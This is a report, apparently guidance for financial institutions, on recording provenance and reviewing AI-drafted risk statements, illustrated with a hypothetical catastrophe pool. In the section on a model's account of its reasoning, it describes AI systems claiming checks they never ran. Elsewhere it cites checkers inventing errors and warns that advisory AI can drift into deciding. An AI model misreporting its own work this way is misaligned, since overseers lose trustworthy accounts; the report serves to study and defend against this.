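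Rerunning a catastrophe model can reveal gaps in the record of the original run. If the modeller repeats run 417 exactly, the result should again be €2,387 million. If it is €2,300 million, the record is missing something that affected the original. Even when the results match, the rerun repeats any mistake in the inputs, including the decision to leave out coastal flooding.

Rerunning a language model once shows much less. Even if 20 reruns all gave the same figure, the model might still give a different one in up to about 14% of cases, at a 95% confidence level. Those reruns would also test only the current version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the log is the only remaining evidence of how it behaved.

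Thomas Herndon could correct *Growth in a Time of Debt* only once he had the working spreadsheet, whose data and formulas let him rerun the calculation.

### Citations that exist but do not support the sentence

A working link shows only that a source exists. The source must also contain the cited passage, and the passage must support the sentence. Deloitte's Australian report attributed quotes to a real court judgment that did not contain them.

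The third point is harder to check because it calls for judgement. The pool's summary could cite the loss table for its statement about property values. The table is real and contains both loss figures, but it doesn't explain the difference between them. A retrieval system may attach such a citation automatically because it fetched the table before writing the answer, but fetching is closer to PROV's "used" than to "wasDerivedFrom".

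The record should hold the exact passage or cell, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a 200-page report for it. It should also label how the statement relates to that source, usually as "quoted or restated", "calculated from" or "inferred from". Inferences deserve the most attention, and a named person should be able to defend each one.

### An AI system's account of its own reasoning

An analyst might ask the model how it arrived at €2.4 billion. The model could reply that it took the figure from the "before reinsurance" column and checked it against run 417. This reply is not provenance, because the model generated it the same way it generated the summary. It may describe what a careful analyst would have done instead of what the model did.

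The same caution applies to the reasoning that some models display before an answer. That text can influence the answer, and a reviewer may find a useful clue in it, such as a misread column heading. But it can leave out things that affected the answer, or describe a check that never took place. Staff should store it as another model output.

Logs from the software around the model are better evidence than the agent's own account. They can show which files the agent opened, which queries it ran and what came back. If an agent reports that it checked the figure against run 417 but the log contains no request for that run, the reviewer should trust the log. Even a complete log can show only that the model received the table, not why it then chose the word "maximum".

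### What content credentials establish

Once a statement leaves the institution, readers may want to know whether they have a genuine copy. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops an open standard for this purpose that covers images, video, audio and documents. A publisher attaches statements about who made a file, and how, when and where, and a digital signature binds them to the file. The system builds on existing technology such as X.509, a widely used format for digital certificates (C2PA, 2025).

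Software can then check that the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and have not changed since the publisher signed them. A reader who received what looked like the pool's annual loss report from an unknown sender could be fairly confident that the pool had issued it if the credentials were valid and the reader trusted the certificate.

A file can have valid credentials and wrong contents. According to an explainer from C2PA, the specifications include no judgement about whether provenance information is true. If the pool signed a report containing "Maximum storm loss €2.4bn", the signature would be valid whether or not the figure was right. The provenance may also be incomplete, because C2PA's *Content Credentials* encourages software makers to let publishers choose which details to include. A file whose valid credentials don't mention AI could still contain AI text.

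Text is also easily separated from its credentials. The documentation for a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, describes three methods in version 2.4 of the standard. One hides the credentials in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. These characters would be lost if a journalist retyped the figure or a language model paraphrased the sentence, both common ways for a loss estimate to spread.

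### A dashboard that shows its evidence

The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues released in September 2026 lets readers trace a rating to the evidence behind it. It rates AI models for "systemic risk" as the EU AI Act uses the term, not in the financial sense. It covers four kinds of risk from the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

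The ratings of 18 models draw on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. Readers can open any risk category to see its benchmarks, each with a one-sentence description and a link to the source. The code and results are public, so others can rerun the tests.

Each test item appears in several versions, and readers can also choose whether the dashboard scores a model on its average or its worst response to each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash look equally safe on average, at 72.4 and 72.3 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 49.3. Across all the models, scores fall by 14 to 37 points from the average to the worst case.

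Another control sets how much a model's capability counts against it. The result is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a separate measure of capability, and *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50 scores 80 when *w* is 0, about 63 when *w* is 0.5, and 50 when *w* is 1. Someone who saw only one of these results would not know how much it depended on the weight.

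Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. The table gives the number who chose 4 or 5.

| What participants reported | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Understanding what the score means | 20 |
| Being able to find sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| Understanding what missing evidence means | 12 |
| Understanding what the score does not represent | 10 |

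The study was small, the participants were a convenience sample, and they judged their own understanding. Nobody tested whether they drew correct conclusions, or whether a plain dashboard would have been less useful to them. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is large and is consistent with the pool's problem. A link from the €2.4 billion tile to run 417 would help board members find the source, but many would not learn from it that the figure excludes floods, so that information has to appear next to the number.

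### Cost, confidentiality and how much to keep

Recording the source of every statement by hand would take a lot of time. If the pool's 1,000 AI outputs a year contained ten statements each, and linking a statement to its source took two minutes, the work would take about 333 hours, nearly as much as the 383 hours of tiered review. Linking only the statements in the 50 outputs that need full review would take about 17 hours, and adding the 250 that need standard review would bring the total to 100. For the remaining 700, software can save the prompt and the answer automatically.

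Faster review makes up for some of this time, because the reviewer no longer has to search for sources, but it is unclear how much. The ECB observes that banks rarely record their losses from poor data systematically, so the benefits of better records are harder to measure than the costs.

A provenance record can be more sensitive than the statement it supports. The pool's caption contains one harmless total, but the data behind it includes the addresses and values of people's homes. A central bank's prompt might name a bank that failed a stress test. Moreau and Missier show how to limit this exposure by referring to restricted material only by an identifier. An outside reader would see that the figure came from run 417 but couldn't open the run. The identifiers need to be neutral, since one like "shortfall-at-Bank-X" would reveal the restricted information.

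Reviewers need fuller access than readers because they have to open a source to check it. The institution should also find out what a hosted provider keeps, since restricting access to the pool's own log does little good if the provider stores the same prompts for longer or lets more people see them.

Text takes up little space, but a storm model's full output can be very large. The pool could delete that output and keep only the data version, settings, random numbers and software version, if it can still run the old software. If its software licence is about to expire, it should keep the output, at least for any figure it has released.

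A sensible minimum retention period for a statement's records is the time during which someone may still rely on the statement or challenge it. For a loss estimate used to buy reinsurance, that lasts until the contract has ended and the pool has settled the claims under it. Herndon obtained his spreadsheet three years after the paper appeared, so a one-year limit would have destroyed the evidence he needed. Unreleased drafts can be deleted sooner, except for discarded answers to a prompt that led to a released statement. Public archive laws may require a ministry or central bank to keep some records longer, while data protection law may require it to delete personal details earlier. The pool can satisfy both by storing home addresses separately from the log and deleting them on their own schedule, but after deleting them it can no longer rerun the model on the original data.

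## Checking the output before release

Reviewers who just read a draft from top to bottom can easily end up judging the writing instead of the facts, so following fixed steps helps. The six steps below are illustrative. No supervisor prescribes them, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in an experiment.

### The review procedure

Suppose a language model drafts this sentence for the hypothetical catastrophe pool's board: "The pool has €2.5 billion available against a 1-in-200-year loss of €2.4 billion, a margin of €100 million, so it can pay its claims after a severe storm."

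| Step | What the reviewer does | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Separates the text into statements that are each true or false | Four statements, on the money available, the loss, the margin and the ability to pay |
| 2. Trace | Opens the source of each statement | The accounts support the €2.5 billion and run 417 supports the €2.4 billion. The margin is a calculation and the ability to pay is an inference |
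| 3. Recompute | Repeats each calculation with unrounded figures | €2,500 million minus €2,387 million is €113 million |
| 4. Look for omissions | Searches the source for conditions missing from the draft | The loss covers wind only and excludes homes worth 6% of insured value |
| 5. Test the conclusion | Compares it with each entry in the limitation record | Including those homes raises the loss to about €2,539 million, €39 million more than the pool has |
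| 6. Decide | Accepts, amends or rejects the text, and records why | Rejects it, because the conclusion fails |

Tracing comes before recomputing because a calculation can be correct and still use the wrong column.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because nothing in the draft points to them. Before opening the draft, the reviewer can read the source and list the conditions a reader would need to know. For this loss, the list would include "wind only", "before reinsurance" and the missing homes.

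The limitation record lists what an analysis leaves out, assumes or cannot support. Some entries don't estimate the size of the effect. For example, the pool does not know how large its flood losses would be, but including them could only raise the total, so they cannot support the draft's conclusion. If a limitation could raise or lower the result, the reviewer should ask the modeller how large the effect might be.

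The reviewer can amend a draft when the correction follows directly from the source, such as replacing €100 million with €113 million. A reviewer who writes a new conclusion becomes its author, so a colleague needs to check it. In the reason for each decision, reviewers should record the kind of error and the step that revealed it. After a few months, the pool could see whether its AI tool mostly omits conditions or misreads numbers.

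### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong statement in AI output or to miss a problem the output did not mention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, calls these errors of commission and omission in its summary of earlier research. The pool's reviewer would make an error of commission by accepting an unsupported cause, and an error of omission by overlooking floods because the summary left them out.

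A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested how doctors respond to bad advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

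| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice made doctors less accurate than good advice did, but not how either group would have done without AI.

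Checking figures against company tables is closer to risk reporting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had chosen themselves. Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Presenting a wind loss as the total storm loss is this last kind of error, because the number is in the table but is described as something else.

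Assigning the check to a manager does not necessarily improve it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper, gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find planted errors in up to five documents. The researchers attributed the same drafts to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee, depending on the group. Managers in the AI tool group had an average F1 score of 0.48 out of 1, and the other labels made no detectable difference on average. Much of the problem may therefore lie in how people check documents, whoever wrote them.

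The label did matter among managers whose organisation charts already listed AI agents. For them, "AI employee" lowered the score by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%. They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI system. This subgroup probably contained only about 190 managers, divided among three labels, so the result needs replication. It does support the FSB's decision to stop suggesting that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

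Experts doing familiar work are often better at resisting bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected their own mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

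Professional training may also help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's.

People may also check less carefully when an answer fits what they already believe. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that participants overrode algorithmic advice when the evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. At the pool, staff who expect property values to drive losses might accept that explanation without checking whether the table supports it.

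A risk specialist reviewing a familiar loss table is probably more like the pathology experts than the online workers. The same specialist may do much worse with a legal summary or a table from another department. No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias among people reviewing catastrophe losses or fiscal stress tests.

### Measures that help reviewers

Of the changes that take little time, forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has the best evidence behind it. Earlier experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that it reduces over-reliance. A risk reviewer can write down the main figure, its conditions and the conclusion that the source supports before opening the draft. For a long report, doing this for the few most important statements would take perhaps 15 minutes.

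Asking the AI system to explain its answer is less dependable. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check a pointer to cell C4, but would have to investigate each reason given in three paragraphs on why the loss rose.

Warnings about particular answers also helped in a newer trial of 72 doctors trained to use AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95%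 interval 1.4 to 13.9). It received all the warnings together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

Other measures had disappointing or mixed results:

- **Bonus pay.** Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus of £0.75 if they ranked in the top 10% for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have.
- **Asking for the right answer.** Workers who had to supply a correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also made fewer false corrections, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers should be able to reject a statement without having to rewrite it.
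- **Choosing sceptics.** Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. For a published loss estimate, a false alarm usually costs less than a missed error.
- **Training.** The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it and still followed wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented some errors.

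Seeding means planting known errors in drafts to see whether reviewers find them. The doctors' trials and the experiments with managers and online workers all used planted errors to measure performance, but none tested whether regular seeding makes reviewers more careful. Seeding is still useful for estimating how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If they also find seven real errors, the drafts probably contained about ten, so about three remain.

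That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Planting swapped digits would overstate how well reviewers find real errors, so most planted errors should be missing conditions or unsupported causal claims. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before release.

### Review capacity when AI raises output

AI can produce drafts faster than an institution can add reviewers. The best evidence comes from software, where developers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests" and colleagues review them before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

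| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers left written comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, since the total volume was 3.1 times as large and 21% of it received a written comment. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of the larger one. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

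He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed about the same, but this measure misses many defects, and harm to maintainability can take years to appear. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its developers chose when to start using it. These results are weak reassurance for a catastrophe pool, because a faulty software change often fails visibly, whereas a wrong estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss may go unnoticed until a storm.

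Other software studies also suggest that volume is a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive AI users may account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no detectable AI use.

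Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce how much people have to read. After open-source projects adopted one, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes. Its data is correlational, and overloaded teams may be the most likely to try AI review.

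The catastrophe pool's tiered review of 1,000 outputs takes about 383 hours a year. If output grew to 3.1 times its current volume with the same mix, review would take about 1,188 hours. With 1.5 times the reviewers, the pool would have 575 hours, less than half of what it would need. The full reviews alone would take 620 hours, so the pool could not finish them even if it stopped checking everything else.

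The pool should therefore limit its output to what reviewers can handle, starting by dropping reports that few people use. It should hold each output until the required review is complete. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance what may be approved without human review. The pool could measure depth by the share of reviews that record which sources the reviewer opened.

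### How many statements to check

A long report may contain hundreds of footnotes or figures, but checking a random sample can reveal whether errors are common. If a share *p* of the statements is wrong, checking *n* random statements finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses this formula for two error rates, one of which is 5.3%, the share of incorrect footnotes in ENISA's report.

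| Statements checked | Chance of finding an error if 5.3% are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 25 | 74% | 22% |
| 50 | 93% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who checked only ten of ENISA's footnotes would probably have found no errors. Checking 50 would very likely have revealed at least one, but on average only two or three of the 26. An error in a sample is therefore a reason to check the rest, because correcting only the sampled footnotes would leave most of the errors in place.

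A sample without errors does not prove that a report has none. If 60 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, 60 checks would find no errors about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for 95% confidence. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of statements are wrong, a reviewer needs 299 checks without an error.

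These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. Suppose instead that 5.3% of statements contain conceptual errors and the reviewer catches 31% of them, as the online workers did. The chance of finding at least one in 50 checks falls from 93% to 56%. After 60 checks that find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%. A careful check of 30 statements may therefore be more useful than a quick check of 100.

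The sample must also be random, because reviewers who choose for themselves tend to pick the opening pages or the statements that are easiest to check. Software can number the statements and draw the sample, taking some from every chapter if different people or tools drafted the chapters. Errors can also cluster, as when one AI edit damages all the links on a page, so reviewers learn less from 50 checks on a few pages than from 50 spread across the report.

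Sampling suits large numbers of similar, minor statements, but the reviewer should check every figure and conclusion that a decision depends on. If a board paper has 200 footnotes and one sentence on whether the pool can pay its claims, the reviewer should always check that sentence, because a random sample could miss it.

### AI systems as checkers

AI checkers can read far more text than people, and some find many errors. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested language models on company financial statements with known errors. In 12 of 14 complete runs under its original prompt, the models caught at least 87% of the errors visible in the data. They had more trouble telling errors from normal discrepancies, such as totals that do not add up because the data omits some items.

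When most statements in a report are correct, an AI checker can raise more false alarms than useful flags. Suppose a report has 1,000 statements, of which 30 are wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It produces 27 useful flags and 97 false alarms. A person has to examine all 124, and may start dismissing them after finding that about four out of five are false alarms.

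A model can also miss most errors when it has too much to check at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd insertions in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% of the planted errors in single documents and 60% in small batches, a difference too small to interpret in their sample. In large batches it found 2.8% and reported errors that were not there.

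Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and a mechanical check of every reported finding against the source. The pool could require an AI checker to quote each passage it flags, and use ordinary software to confirm that the passage exists. This would remove many invented findings but not catch errors the checker missed, so a report without flags still needs human review.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past both. In between, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share that each checker misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both, more than five times the rate for independent checkers.

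A model that checks its own summary is likely to miss the errors it made when writing it. If it omits "wind only" from the summary, it may also miss the omission when checking. Another company's model may behave differently, but it may have learned from similar text, so its errors are not necessarily independent. The pool can measure the overlap by planting 100 errors and counting how many both checkers miss. If each misses ten and six of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 6%.

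Checkers can also influence each other. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. A second checker should therefore reach its own verdict before seeing the first one's. A blanket instruction to ignore earlier findings can also suppress helpful corrections. A person can compare the two verdicts once both checkers have finished.

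Checks are probably most useful when they combine different methods. Software can compare digits and units exactly, a language model can look for contradictions, and a specialist can judge whether the conclusion follows.

### Institutions that rely on the same model

When several institutions use the same AI model, they can all make the same error at once. Suppose ten insurers each ask a model to summarise a technical report on flood risk, and each summary has a 10% chance of omitting a crucial warning. On average, one insurer misses the warning. If the omissions are independent, the chance that at least five miss it is about 0.2%. If the insurers use the same model and it omits the warning for all of them or none, that chance is 10%.

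The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so an insurer that looks only at its own error rate would not see the difference. The danger is that many insurers will make the same error at once. If they all underestimate the same flood, they may all hold too little capital when it arrives. A supervisor that used the same model to read their reports might also miss the error.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that uniform models can give financial institutions similar exposures and make them react similarly to shocks. They compare this with dependence on a small set of credit-scoring models. They also warn that users who trust a tool too much can neglect other sources of information, and that many can abandon it at once if an error is discovered.

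Cecchetti and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but do not measure how far different models' errors overlap. Institutions that share a model still use different data, prompts and reviewers, so their errors will rarely coincide perfectly. But buying from different software vendors may add little variety if the products run on the same underlying model, so an institution should ask its vendors which model they use. Supervisors can see the overall pattern better because they can ask every firm.

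### Whether an adviser becomes the decision-maker

Institutions often respond to these problems by limiting AI to advice and leaving decisions to people. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that this limit will not last. They say that as AI becomes cheaper and performs better, authorities use it for increasingly important tasks, often without formally deciding to. Staff come to trust and depend on it until there may be no alternative to accepting its advice, at which point the AI is making the decisions in practice, whatever its official role.

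They consider the problem most serious in macroprudential policy, which aims to protect the financial system as a whole. A supervisor checking routine compliance has plenty of data and soon learns about mistakes. Systemic crises are rare and each differs from the last; a typical OECD country has one about every 43 years. Officials could therefore come to trust an AI system over years of routine work, then get bad advice from it in a crisis, when they would have little time to check it.

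The software company's experience fits part of this argument. People could still reject changes, but they increasingly approved them without comment or left them to automated review. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes a similar point about public administration, where a person may remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine.

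Other evidence suggests the outcome is not inevitable. The pathology experts changed sides in response to AI advice in only 67 of 560 assessments, and about 30% of the doctors in Pakistan did not consult the model at all. The doctors who saw warnings were better at resisting bad advice, so the design of a review process can change how much people defer. But these experiments were short, and Danielsson and Uthemann are concerned with dependence that grows over years. Nobody appears to have followed officials long enough to test their prediction.

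Effective review depends heavily on whether staff can still reach an answer without the AI. A reviewer who has the pool's loss table can reject a bad summary and write a correct one the same afternoon. A finance minister who receives an AI analysis of a banking crisis at midnight may have nothing to compare it with. The argument is more convincing for crisis advice than for summaries of existing results, though a pool that stopped training people to read its storm model would gradually lose the ability to check its summaries too.

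Danielsson and Uthemann propose running AI systems from several vendors, trained on different data. This could reveal disagreement, but officials who had lost the skill to judge the answers would still not know which to trust. An institution could also have staff produce some analyses without AI, at least once a year for each important kind of decision, and compare them with the AI's output. For crisis work, it could rehearse with the AI system switched off and record which questions staff could not answer in time.

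## Keeping limitations attached and correcting what was released

After a reviewer approves a statement with its conditions, readers may later see it without them. An institution therefore needs ways to keep the conditions attached to the statement and a procedure for correcting released errors.

### What a limitation record holds

The table shows a limitation record for the hypothetical catastrophe pool's 1-in-200-year loss of €2.4 billion.

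| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Wind damage to insured homes on one coast, before reinsurance |
| Exclusions | Coastal flooding, and homes worth 6% of insured value that the software could not locate |
| Data date | 31 December 2025 |
| Assumptions | Builders' prices do not rise after a large storm |
| Uncertainty | €2.0 billion to €2.9 billion, the range from run 417 |
| Unsupported uses | Calling the figure a maximum, or concluding from it that the pool can pay every claim |
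| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if insured value grows by 5% or the storm model changes |

The modeller should fill in the record when the run finishes, because whoever summarises the result later may not know that the run excluded coastal flooding. The entry on unsupported uses especially helps people outside the modelling team, who may not realise which uses an exclusion rules out.

The caveat "Results are subject to uncertainty" is true of every estimate the pool has ever made, so a board member can't act on it. A more useful caveat would be: "This loss excludes flooding and 6% of insured homes by value. Including those homes alone raises it to about €2.54 billion, €39 million more than the pool has." A board that read the first version would probably approve the existing reserves, but one that read the second would have to find more money or knowingly accept the gap.

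The analyst can choose which caveats to print beside a figure by asking, for each one, which decision would change if a reader missed it. If no decision would change, the caveat can stay in the record. Printing all seven fields under every number would make readers more likely to skip the one that matters.

### How caveats get lost

Small losses at each hand-off add up quickly. Suppose a figure passes through four hand-offs, each with an 80% chance (an invented number) of preserving its caveat. If the losses are independent, the caveat reaches the end 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For it to arrive 90% of the time, each hand-off would need to preserve it about 97% of the time.

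If three caveats each have an independent 41% chance of reaching the reader, all three do only 7% of the time. Putting them in one short phrase, such as "wind only, before reinsurance, some homes missing", helps because people are more likely to copy or drop the phrase as a whole.

The pool's caveats disappeared at two hand-offs, the AI summary and the dashboard tile. Whoever writes the board paper could avoid both by taking the figure from the analyst's table.

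### Caveats, status labels and expiry dates

The most dependable way to keep a condition attached to a number is to include it in the name of the quantity. If the pool's database stores "1-in-200-year wind loss before reinsurance" and "€2.4bn" as one item, software can block exports of the number alone. In a chart, the same words should be part of the image so that they also appear in screenshots.

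A status label shows readers how far they can rely on a figure. British statisticians mark some new series as "official statistics in development" while testing them. The pool could use five labels: draft, preliminary, reviewed, superseded and withdrawn. It would label a figure superseded if the figure was right when released but a newer one has replaced it, and withdrawn if the figure should not have been released.

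Dashboard tiles need an expiry date because an old number looks like a new one. When the date passes, the tile should hide the number and show whom to ask for an update. If the number were only greyed out, people could still quote it. An expired tile could be a nuisance during a crisis, so the dashboard's owner should be able to extend the date once, giving their name and a reason.

Software can also check for changes in tone. In *From dictionaries to AI*, a feature in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review*, Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify sentences from 43 issues of the review by whether they suggested rising or falling risk. They propose a dashboard that compares the tone of successive drafts with the risk rankings staff have agreed. It would flag a chapter that had become calmer or more alarming without any change in the analysis. It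 probably wouldn't detect the loss of "wind only", because those words have no particular tone.

### Fixed wording for probabilities

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so some institutions define them numerically. The table compares the main terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, with those in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the analytic standard of the US intelligence agencies.

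| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

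A recession with a 60% probability is "likely" under ICD 203 but not under the IPCC scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", while ICD 203's ranges meet only at their endpoints. An institution should choose one scale and name it wherever it uses these terms.

Neither scale helps much with extreme losses. The pool's 0.5% yearly probability of such a loss is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and below the bottom of the ICD 203 scale. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is about 14%, which is merely "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A probability term therefore needs a time period stated with it.

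Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence. ICD 203 tells analysts not to combine the two in one sentence, since readers could easily misunderstand "we have high confidence that a crisis is unlikely".

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Without the numerical ranges, readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this only to 66%. Putting the ranges in a pop-up note or behind a link brought no substantial improvement. This matters for dashboards, which often put definitions in pop-up notes to save space.

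Staff may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust in the institution. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words. A numerical range such as "€2.0 billion to €2.9 billion" is therefore probably less damaging to trust than "there is some uncertainty", and it is more informative.

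### What readers make of AI-use labels

An "AI-generated" label shows how a text was produced, but not whether anyone checked it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers judged labelled headlines to be less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Readers assumed that an AI system had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

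Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such effect with longer texts. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI system was the author. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate they found the message. Neither experiment tested whether a label makes people check figures more carefully, which is what a risk manager would want.

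An AI-use label therefore cannot replace a caveat about the figure. The label can still be useful, and the law sometimes requires it, but it should describe both what the AI system did and what people checked. For example, the pool could write: "A language model drafted this summary. The risk department checked its figures and conclusions against the storm model's results on 4 February 2026."

### SPOT, an indicator built from news

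An indicator from economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) shows how limitations can get lost even when researchers state them. In *A SPOT in the dark*, a working paper the ECB published on 29 July 2026, Kellner, Lang and colleagues used a language model to measure the "severity and probability of triggers" (SPOT). A trigger is an event, such as a war or a bank failure, that could expose weaknesses in the economy or financial system.

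GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, processed about 1.07 million *Financial Times* articles from January 2005 to May 2026. It discarded the 39% that were not mainly about economics or finance. It flagged 146,170 of the remaining 653,961 as signalling an event that could severely harm the euro area within a year. It then rated each event from 0 to 3 for both probability and severity, and recorded its likely timing and source.

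SPOT for a given month is the sum of probability × severity over all articles, divided by the number of economic and financial articles. An article that signals no trigger counts as zero. If a month had 100 articles, 20 of which scored 2 for both probability and severity while the rest signalled no trigger, SPOT would be 0.8 (20 × 4 ÷ 100). Kellner and colleagues then smooth the series with a three-month average. The quarterly values averaged 1.06 and peaked at 2.22.

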